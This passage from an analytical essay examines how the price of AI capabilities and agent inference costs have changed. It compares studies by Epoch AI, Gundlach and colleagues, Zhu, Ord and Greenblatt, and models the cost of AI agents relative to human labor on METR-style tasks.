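To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They divided the yearly rates of price decline for open-weight models by the yearly fall in hardware costs, which left factors of 3.2 on GPQA and 3.3 on AIME. They attribute this threefold yearly improvement to algorithms, a term that here covers everything except hardware and profit margins, including better training data and smaller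 models that match larger ones.

The threefold figure depends on the assumed fall in hardware costs and, even more, on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the title of the Epoch AI estimate they cite gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the result to just over 3.5. Among all open-weight models on GPQA, including those off the frontier, the hardware-adjusted price for a given score rose slightly, though the interval also included a modest fall. The threefold rate therefore describes the best-value open models, and the typical open model improved much less.

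### The score for a given price

The same data can show how fast scores rose when cost stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a yearly trend to the logit of the scores, first ignoring cost and then controlling for it:

| Test | Yearly trend, ignoring cost | Yearly trend at fixed cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
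| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.6 | 2.2 | 15% |

These trends are again for models on the price-performance frontier. On GPQA, a trend of 1.30 would raise a score from 50% to 79% in a year, while a trend of 0.68 would raise it to 66%, preserving somewhat more than half of the 29-point gain. The two AIME trends would raise a score from 50% to 93% and 90%, a difference of 3 points.

Holding cost fixed reduced the trend more on GPQA than on AIME because spending grew faster on GPQA. Multiplying the cost by ten went with a gain of only 0.57 on the logit scale on GPQA, compared with 1.5 on AIME. (The paper does not give the base of its price logarithm, but its results agree with one another only if the base is 10.) In a regression of this kind, the reduction in the trend equals the effect of spending times the yearly growth in the logarithm of spending. The GPQA reduction of 0.62 therefore implies that the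 cost of frontier models on that test grew about twelvefold a year. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, cost only about doubled each year.

This also resolves an apparent conflict with Ord, who attributed 92% of one model's gain on OTIS Mock AIME to longer answers. He compared one reasoning model with its predecessor. Gundlach and colleagues' sample mixes cheap and expensive models from many companies, and new cheap models held down the average.

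Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL training may have helped more with mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of an answer. But RL training tends to lengthen answers, so this can only be part of the explanation. Their cost measure also combines longer reasoning with larger models, so the 48% reduction on GPQA does not measure inference scaling alone. When a new training method makes long answers useful for the first time, a regression that holds cost fixed attributes much of the gain to spending.

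Seven models in the sample set a new top score on GPQA, and their scores rose at 1.00 a year whether or not the regression controlled for cost. But release date alone accounts for 97% of the variation in those seven scores, leaving almost nothing for cost to explain. Looking only at record-setters also leaves out every cheaper, lower-scoring model released in the same months, and those models are needed to see how much the extra spending raised scores. For AIME, which had five record-setters, the same regression gives a large negative effect for spending, which would implausibly mean that spending more made models worse at mathematics. Samples this small can show that records rose steadily, but not whether they would have done so without higher spending.

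Another baseline is the trend among record-setting models, which was 1.00, compared with 1.30 for all models on the price-performance frontier. The fixed-cost trend of 0.68 is about a third below the first figure and about half below the second. A simpler check is to find the best GPQA score available under various spending limits. Those scores levelled off while the unrestricted record kept rising. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the limits made little difference.

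### The rising cost of the best model

The cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on the three tests, even as most token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical case in which inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement requires 100 times as much of it, so running the new best model costs 10 times as much. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench Verified. The range of 3 to 18 comes from five to seven record-setting models per test, so it is only a rough guide.

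A simple calculation connects this to the fixed-budget score. Suppose that frontier cost rises tenfold a year and the price of any given capability falls tenfold a year. This year's best model costs $10 per task and next year's costs $100. A year after that, the capability that cost $100 is available for $10. A customer who never spends more than $10 has waited two years for one year of progress at the frontier. In general, if the price of a given capability falls by a factor f each year and frontier cost rises by a factor g,

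pace at a fixed budget = pace of the frontier × log f / (log f + log g)

With f between 5 and 10 and g between 3 and 18, progress at a fixed budget is 36% to 68% as fast as progress at the frontier. This assumes steady rates that are the same at every level of capability, which the GPQA groups show is not the case. But it roughly indicates how much of the headline progress someone gets if their budget doesn't grow.

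Ord and Denain disagree over whether inference costs will remain a burden. In his reply for Epoch AI, Denain observed that Ord compared the running costs only of models that were the best available when they came out. That comparison shows how the cost of frontier models changes, but not how the price of each capability changes afterwards. Denain imagines that the first AI able to perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If costs fell at the fastest rate he considers plausible, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

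The high cost is temporary for a customer who needs a particular job done, but it returns with every new model for a customer who always needs the newest capability. AI developers mostly need the newest capability. Gundlach and colleagues point out that RL training requires a developer to run its models on many increasingly difficult problems, so a rise in the cost of running the best models probably makes training more expensive too.

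A researcher who pays the high early price for a test can see capabilities that many people will be able to afford a year or two later. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the combination of these two trends as a challenge for anyone preparing for capabilities that are "around the corner".

### Why the estimates disagree

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the highest estimates of how fast prices fall. They found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year, and that the rate for other tests and scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. They measured the price per token of models that reached a given score, but did not count how many tokens the models used. If the price per token falls 40-fold but the newer model uses five times as many tokens, the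 cost of an answer falls only eightfold.

Gundlach and colleagues did count tokens, and they give that as one reason their figures are lower. They also had nearly ten times as many models per test, and their data began a year later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. Cottier and colleagues had cautioned that the fastest price falls were recent and might not persist.

Erol and colleagues (2025) estimated cost-of-pass, their term for the expected cost of getting one correct answer. It equals the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds, so a model that charges 10 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents. According to Gundlach and colleagues, cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME. Cost-of-pass does not hold the score fixed. A model that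 charges 1 cent an attempt and succeeds a tenth of the time has a cost-of-pass of only 10 cents, so it is a cheaper source of correct answers than the first model, as long as someone can recognise them.

In Denain's FrontierMath comparison, which also counts tokens, cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. He put the general trend "very roughly" at 5 to 10 times a year and wrote that Epoch AI would follow with a more rigorous analysis.

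Luke Emberson and David Roodman published that analysis in September 2026 as *The plunging price of thought*. Epoch AI's headline described the price as "falling 13x year over year". According to *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, Emberson and Roodman used five tests with data from 2023 onwards: OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond and two sets of game puzzles. For each score and date, they found the cheapest model that could reach that score, accounting for the tokens it used. The cost fell by an average of 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

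Prices fell much faster in their most striking example than on average. OpenAI's o3 answered 81.25% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at an average cost of 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. That 725-fold fall is at least 80-fold a year. Mathematics prices fell 50% to 52% per quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year, and game puzzle prices fell 39% to 43% per quarter, or 7- to 9-fold a year.

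The price of a capability also fell fastest when the capability was new. Averaged over the five tests, the price fell 66% per quarter just after a model first reached a score, and 32% per quarter two years later. Those rates compound to about 75-fold and 5-fold declines a year. Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA groups show a similar pattern, with the fastest falls at the highest scores. A study of the newest capabilities will therefore find a much faster decline than a study of old ones, even if both measure it correctly.

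The slowest estimate comes from an economist's price index in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated a single capability number for each of 782 models from their results on 64 tests. The calculation used the models with both a price and a capability estimate.

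Capability became cheaper because new models arrived at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Almost none of this decline came from companies cutting prices. The posted price of an existing model fell by about 7% a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7%. The decline came in steps, and two months account for half of it: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano did. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

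Zhu's figure is an average over the whole market, whereas Emberson and Roodman's is based on the cheapest model at each score. That explains only part of the difference between the two figures. When Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the lowest price fell 1.6-fold a year for the median level of January 2025 and 2.3-fold a year for a higher level. Both levels were fairly ordinary even at the start, and the other two studies also found that prices fell more slowly at lower or older levels. A per-token price index also misses any savings from using fewer tokens.

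The measured rate of price decline may also depend on how models are weighted. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, the price of a given capability fell about 7-fold a year when every model counted equally, and about 22-fold when the most-used models counted more. Because the data cover only one marketplace, Zhu takes this as evidence of only the direction of the effect.

| Study | What it prices | Yearly fall |
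|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues (Epoch AI) | tokens from a model with a given score | 9 to 900 times |
| Emberson and Roodman (Epoch AI) | the cheapest way to reach a given score | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running a test at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Denain (Epoch AI) | FrontierMath at about 27% | about 5 times |
| Erol and colleagues | one correct answer | 3.2 and 24.5 times |
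| Zhu | tokens at a given capability, market average | 1.7 times |

In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, Zhu also concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose as fast as token prices fell. Zhu withdrew that result in the November revision. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't contradict the 13-fold estimate.

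Gundlach and colleagues' range is the most useful of these for judging inference scaling because they count the tokens a reasoning model uses and publish their method and uncertainty in detail. Emberson and Roodman's figure is only slightly higher, despite covering a longer period and different tests.

### What makes the same answer cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues' figures allow a rough division of the fall among its causes. The factors multiply, and the last of them is what remains when the rate for all models is divided by the rate for open ones:

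| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Remaining difference between all models and open ones | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

The researchers attribute the remaining difference to competition, which forces companies with closed models to accept lower profit margins. The difference could also come partly from technical advances that those companies kept to themselves. PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze token prices within six weeks in 2026.

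Distillation is one of the main algorithmic improvements. A developer has a strong model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trains a smaller model to imitate it. A model a tenth of the size uses about a tenth of the compute per token. The developer has to build the expensive model first, so some of the cheap capability depends on earlier spending on frontier models.

Developers can also build mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of the network's many separate blocks, called experts. Gundlach and colleagues found that these models made up much of the open-weight price-performance frontier at moderate and high cost, while ordinary models were the better value at the lowest scores. They caution that mixture-of-experts models also tend to be newer and may have other advantages.

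Denain lists several ways to serve an unchanged model more cheaply. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This makes better use of chips that would otherwise often sit idle waiting for data from memory. With sparse attention, the model uses only some of the earlier text to generate each new token. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and compressing them lets a chip handle more requests at once.

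The cost of an answer is the number of tokens times the price per token, so savings from shorter reasoning and lower prices compound. A higher price can also offset the saving from shorter reasoning. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 used fewer tokens, but its higher price per token cancelled much of the saving.

Developers sometimes offer a flagship's performance in a cheaper model within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as performing like Fable 5.1 on much of the same work. It also reports that Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than the older Opus 5. The performance comparison is Anthropic's own and covers only part of what the models do. Gemini 3.1 Pro took a few months to beat a rival company's model,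 GPT-5.2 Pro, on ARC-AGI at a small fraction of the cost.

If this becomes common, the high price of a new flagship will matter less to customers who can wait and more to the company that has to recover its training costs. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would find it hard to earn large profits from a short-lived lead.

### Why the fall may slow or mislead

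Denain doubts that small models can keep catching up indefinitely. He thinks a model below some minimum size probably can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however well a developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more often on tasks unlike those they were trained on. They do disproportionately well on standard tests, so the price of reaching a given score on those tests may fall faster than the price of dependable work.

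Training aimed at the tests has a similar effect and may explain part of the fall in cost on ARC-AGI. Zhu's results suggest that it could greatly affect general price estimates too. Six of the nine tests Zhu could check behaved differently for models from different years, as they would if later models had trained on the questions. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, but in two of Zhu's three methods it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 53–59% to 30–32%. In the third method, which gave the main estimate of 40%, the reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

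Zhu's check does not prove contamination, because models from different years differ in other ways too. But it shows that a price index can be fragile even when everyone agrees on which models are better. The index depends on how much better one model is than another, and the suspect tests strongly affected those gaps.

The price of an answer can also fall more than the compute behind it. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* describes Emberson and Roodman's suggestion that a company can charge extra for a new capability while nobody else offers it, then loses that premium when competitors catch up. Part of the fast early price drop would then come from lower profits. Emberson and Roodman did not test this, but it would help explain why the price decline slows from 66% to 32% per quarter as a capability ages.

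Prices could also be too low to last. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that companies with spare capacity have been selling tokens below the cost of production to win customers, much as companies did in newly opened electricity markets. The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned a gross margin of about 30% on GPT-5, which implies that at least one flagship model sold for more than its running cost. Selling below cost also would not by itself explain why prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

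The estimates also assume a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Most don't, because switching means testing the new model and rewriting software built around the old one. The prices businesses pay have fallen more slowly than the price of a given GPQA score. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, while list prices in Zhu's data barely changed in the months to July. Some of the difference probably came from businesses moving to cheaper models, since the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September.

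Scarce compute could interrupt the decline in prices. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that the price of AI compute is under pressure because models are becoming more complex and more people and agents are using them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 finding that five large cloud companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so most developers would have few suppliers to choose from in a shortage. Ramp's figures show no sustained rise in token prices so far. But token prices depend on demand for chips as well as on how efficiently models use them, so in a shortage an answer could become more expensive even as the compute needed to produce it fell.

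## Are AI agents getting costlier relative to human labor?

An AI agent can cost more per task without becoming more expensive relative to human labor. Suppose last year's agent did a job for $2 that would take a software engineer half an hour, and this year's agent does a job for $16 that would take the engineer four hours. At $120 an hour, the engineer would charge $60 for the first job and $480 for the second, so the agent costs a thirtieth as much as the engineer in both cases.

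Dividing an agent's bill by the hours a person would need for the same task removes the effect of task length. The agent in the example costs $4 for each of those hours in both years, however long it runs. If this hourly cost rises faster than wages, agents are getting more expensive relative to human labor, and using more inference to complete longer tasks will eventually make them uncompetitive. If it stays flat, the bill grows only because the tasks are longer.

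The research organisation METR measures how long tasks take humans by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and timing the successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then tests AI models on the same tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. In its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR compares two trends for leading models. Horizons double every seven months in the long-run trend and every four months in the more recent one.

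### Ord's reading of METR's cost chart

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), asks whether hourly costs have risen along with these horizons. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they stay equally competitive with people. If costs grow faster than that, he writes, METR's trend becomes "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what is possible regardless of cost.

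Ord asked METR what its tests had cost but learned that he could not use the totals to answer his question. METR lets each model keep working until its performance stops improving, and sometimes well past that point, so the total overstates the cost of reaching a given horizon by a different amount for each model. He instead used a chart in METR's report on GPT-5 that plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent, with both axes logarithmic.

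On such a chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1, because doubling both the cost and the task length leaves the cost per hour unchanged. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that touched the model's curve. He calls the point where they touch the sweet spot, and the model's hourly cost is lowest there. Below the sweet spot, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and above it, by less than 10%.

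Ord also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He concedes that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but he needed a rule for where each plateau begins because METR had run some models much further into their plateaus than others.

| Model and point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work |
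|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4, start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | about $13 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer, at best | $120 |

The two GPT-5 figures show how quickly returns diminish. A 45-minute horizon cost about $10 and a two-hour horizon about $240, so a horizon less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much.

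Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that METR's trend depended partly on increases in inference compute that could not continue. He expected practical uses of agents to fall further and further behind the headline horizons.

He had doubts about his own figures. OpenAI's reasoning models looked strangely expensive next to models from Anthropic and xAI, and METR had apparently estimated their costs from the price of o1. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. If o3 really cost a third as much, its $350 would become about $117, just under the human rate. A later METR chart, which counted tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest, and this strengthened his suspicion.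 (METR cautions that differences in setup can make such token comparisons misleading.)

Ord also wanted a larger and more representative set of models, a plot of hourly cost against release date, and a calculated trend. With so few curves, overpriced models with long horizons could have produced much of the correlation.

Ord's method of dividing cost by horizon on this chart also overstates what a two-hour task costs. On METR's charts of this type, a run that has not finished within a given budget counts as a failure. The horizontal axis therefore shows the most a model may spend on any one task, and many tasks cost less. A two-hour horizon also depends partly on successes at tasks of four hours or more, which tend to need the largest budgets. Ord's method divides a budget large enough for those long tasks by only two hours.

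### Larger jobs and harder spending

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed Ord's conclusion in early 2026. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he argues that a gain should count as inference scaling only if it comes from spending a larger fraction of what a person would cost. By that standard, an agent that uses twice as many tokens on a job twice as long is just doing a bigger job.

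Ord and Greenblatt largely agree on what to measure, since this fraction is the agent's hourly cost divided by the human wage, but they disagree about how it has changed. Ord's most worrying figures come from the far end of each curve, where a model has nearly stopped improving. Greenblatt focuses more on the length of task a model can complete before its curve begins to flatten.

He expects an agent's costs on short tasks to grow roughly in line with task length, as a person's do. Past some length, the agent's cost becomes a growing fraction of the human cost. A better model extends the range in which costs stay proportional. For example, spending 3% of the human cost might give an old model a one-hour horizon and a new model a four-hour horizon. Running the new model at its horizon would cost four times as much, but a company could repeat this kind of improvement many times without the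 agent's cost getting any closer to a person's. If the new model did better only when it could spend nearly as much as a person would cost, further improvements of this kind would soon make the agent more expensive than a person.

Greenblatt suspects that most of the gains in 2025 did not come from spending a larger fraction of what human labor would cost. He makes an exception for AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thinks some of the main advances were ways to make good use of much more inference. His charts explain the distinction clearly, but they use invented data, which he labels as fake, so they are not evidence for his view of 2025.

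His essay also describes a case that would support Ord. In areas where answers are easy to check, he expects a long period when extra inference still helps but gives poor returns, so that doubling the horizon might take eight times the compute. Each doubling would then make the agent four times as expensive relative to a person. An agent that started at 1% of the human cost would cost as much as a person once its horizon had grown tenfold.

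One reader of Greenblatt's essay suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. A later reanalysis of METR's published run data comes close to that test, and its results support Greenblatt. For each model, the analyst took successful runs on tasks near the model's horizon and divided the estimated cost of the tokens by the human cost. The ratio was about 3% for recent leading models and had not risen from one to the next. The analyst also recalculated the horizons with spending limited to 1/4 and to 1/32 of the human cost, and they still doubled about every three months under both limits.

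The reanalysis also suggests how large the budget problem in Ord's method is. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the model needed a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range, because of the longer tasks.

The 3% figure is less certain than the flat trend. It leaves out failed runs, and including them noticeably raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3, though it changed little for most other models. The analyst had only total token counts and assumed an even split between input and output. METR's contractors also began without background knowledge of the task, so they probably took longer than an experienced employee would. Such an employee would cost less, which would make the agent's cost a larger fraction of the human's. Still, the analysis covers more models than Ord's and measures the cost of actual runs,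 so it is better evidence about the trend.

### When retries cost more than a person

A low cost per attempt may not be enough if most attempts fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes a simple model of how success falls with task length. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate therefore halves with every additional *h* hours of task length, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon:

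chance of success on a task of *t* hours = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If the user keeps restarting the agent until it succeeds, the average number of attempts is 2^(*t*/*h*). Suppose each attempt costs *c* dollars per hour of task length and a person earns *w* dollars an hour. The agent then costs *c* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*h*) per success, and the person costs *w* × *t*. Dividing one by the other gives

cost per success relative to a human = (*c*/*w*) × 2^(*t*/*h*)

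The table shows this for an agent whose attempts cost a tenth of the human wage and for one whose attempts cost a hundredth.

| Task length | Chance of success | Relative cost, *c*/*w* = 1/10 | Relative cost, *c*/*w* = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × *h* | 50% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 × *h* | 25% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 3.3 × *h* | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 × *h* | 3% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 6.6 × *h* | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 10 × *h* | 0.1% | 102 | 10 |

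An agent that costs a tenth of the human wage loses its advantage on tasks longer than 3.3*h*. Cutting its price by another factor of ten only doubles that limit, to 6.6*h*. The break-even length is *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*), so it grows in proportion to the horizon but only logarithmically as the price falls.

For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the limit is 6.6 hours at a tenth of the wage and 13.3 hours at a hundredth. Doubling the horizon to four hours at a tenth of the wage would also raise the limit to 13.3 hours. On the better estimates, the price of a given capability takes a year or somewhat more to fall tenfold, while the horizon doubles every four to seven months on METR's two trends. On this model, longer horizons extend the range of affordable work faster than cheaper tokens do.

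These results assume that every failure is detected at no cost. That is nearly true when automatic tests can check a program, but much less so when a person has to read a legal brief or inspect a design. If checking each attempt takes a person 20% of the time needed to do the task, the relative cost becomes (*c*/*w* + 0.2) × 2^(*t*/*h*), and at *c*/*w* = 1/10 the limit falls from 3.3*h* to 1.7*h*. Even if inference were free, the limit would be only 2.3*h*, because beyond that length checking the attempts would take the person longer than doing the task. Undetected failures could be more expensive still.

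The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, so that a failed task might succeed on a retry, but METR's results show that this is often wrong. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying wastes money on tasks that always fail and is unnecessary on those that always succeed.

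A user can avoid this problem by trying the agent once and giving the job to a person if it fails. The average cost relative to a human is then

*c*/*w* + (1 − chance of success)

At *c*/*w* = 1/10, this comes to 0.6 on tasks of length *h*, which is worse than the 0.2 in the table but doesn't depend on retries working. The agent is still worth trying up to the same limit of 3.3*h*, where its chance of success equals its relative cost. Beyond that limit the loss is small, since one wasted attempt adds at most 10% to the human cost. The very large ratios at the bottom of the table apply only to someone who keeps retrying indefinitely.

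Another assumption is that the chance of failing stays constant throughout a task. A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that it falls as an agent gets further into the task, and Ord has said that this is probably right. One way to represent this is to replace *t*/*h* in the exponent with (*t*/*h*)^*k*, where a *k* below 1 means the risk declines. With *k* at 0.7, an agent that costs a tenth of the human wage breaks even at 5.6*h* instead of 3.3*h*, and one that costs a hundredth breaks even at 15*h* instead of 6.6*h*. This tenfold price cut therefore adds nearly three times as much task length as it does in the original model. The two versions give similar success rates on tasks near the horizon and differ mainly on much longer ones, for which there is less data.

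Splitting a long task into checked stages would help more. On a task of length 4*h*, an agent costs 1.6 times as much as a person if it has to start again after every failure. If a user could divide the task into four stages of length *h* and check each one before continuing, the agent would cost 0.2 times as much as a person, because a failure would waste only one stage. But METR designs its tasks to be hard to split into independent pieces.

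### Costs of 2026 models

No published cost data for 2026 models settles the dispute between Ord and Greenblatt. METR's tracker lists time horizons for many of these models but not the matching costs, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Other tests report what agents cost per task, but comparing that with the cost of human labor also requires knowing how long a person would take.

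*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long command-line tasks, reports the highest costs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate and by far the highest total cost. It spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't, or $838 per solved task when failures are included. At the $120 hourly rate from Ord's chart, Astra would be cheaper than an engineer only if the tasks it solved would have taken the engineer more than about seven hours on average. Hunyuan hy4 cost $19 per solved task, equivalent to less than ten minutes of the engineer's time, but it solved fewer tasks, and those may have been easier.

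In the reliability model, a failed attempt costs the same as a successful one. But Astra's failures cost more than six times as much as its successes, and between 83% and 99% of the money spent on each model in the test went to tasks it never solved. A user could save much of this by stopping the agent sooner, at the risk of losing some late successes. Conclusions about what agents cost therefore depend heavily on when the tester stops them.

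Comparing models on the same tasks is useful even without human times, because the human cost is the same for every model. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of the same test, reports a cost of about $26 per task for GPT-5.4 and about $21 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, newer models that also solved far more tasks. Across these models, agents became cheaper relative to people as they improved, which is what Greenblatt would expect.

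But the choice of model can matter more than any trend. On AI research and development tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at an average of $89.90 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Anyone who tracks only the top scorer would record a cost more than five times as high for a score 0.018 higher.

Other results also suggest, as Ord found, that agents are expensive to run near the limit of their ability. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long professional tasks in ordinary computer programs, the number of tokens needed rises steeply as agents complete more of the tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models with token limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Newer models usually reached higher scores at these large budgets, where they solved harder tasks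 more reliably. But the researchers counted tokens, not how long the tasks would take people. If the harder tasks would also take people longer, the agents' cost may not have risen as a fraction of the human cost.

In July 2026, METR (2026) compared agents and people on one problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, but called this estimate highly uncertain.

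GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become ...*, GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The newer agents were therefore competitive with people at small budgets, where the older ones had been worth nothing. The contest had taken an estimated $250,000 worth of human work, so even the newer agents could replace only a small part of it.

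In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Cunningham, who works at METR, argues that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than a person or not do it at all. If so, a sensible buyer would rarely pay o3's $350 an hour, because they would switch to a person first.

METR's experiment also shows that inference can be a small part of an agent's cost. The agents had continuous access to four servers of specialised chips for testing their ideas, and these tests accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have reduced the cost of those runs by only 10% to 30%. METR thought a more efficient setup would greatly reduce the cost of the improvements the agents found, but was unlikely to help them find larger ones.

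## When is a costly answer still an advance?

Once an agent or a person finds a NanoGPT speedup, everyone who later trains the model can use it. Ord's argument is about answers that a company has to produce again for every customer, so it has less force when one answer serves many people or when a developer can train a better model on the answers. The average cost also matters less when someone needs only one answer to do serious harm.

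### Answers that many people can use

A proof, a program or the design of a useful molecule can be expensive to find but almost free to copy, so its cost is spread over its uses, much as a training cost is spread over queries. Suppose an agent spends $2,000 on inference to write a routine that saves a company a hundredth of a cent each time its servers run it. The routine pays for itself after 20 million runs. If the agent had spent the $2,000 summarising one customer's emails, the whole cost would have fallen on a single use.

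Mathematics is the clearest case of a costly answer that is still an advance, because a proven theorem "stays proven", as djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. By contrast, programs go out of date, and a promising molecule may fail in trials. Mathematics also has some of the best data on cost.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 that were open in August 2026. He picked conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, which ends after $300 is spent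 or 72 hours pass, whichever comes first.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which raised the total solved to 5. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

The benchmark run measures what Astra can do with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000 on average. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, suggests that this is a modest price for solving an important open problem.

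The same run also shows results under a higher limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software counted spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Failed attempts therefore continued until they had cost $545 to $572. To correct for this, Epoch AI later counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less, which excluded a disproof that cost $405. Under the higher limit, Astra solved three problems for a total of about $37,000.

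| Attempts counted | Total cost | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run, $300 limit | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
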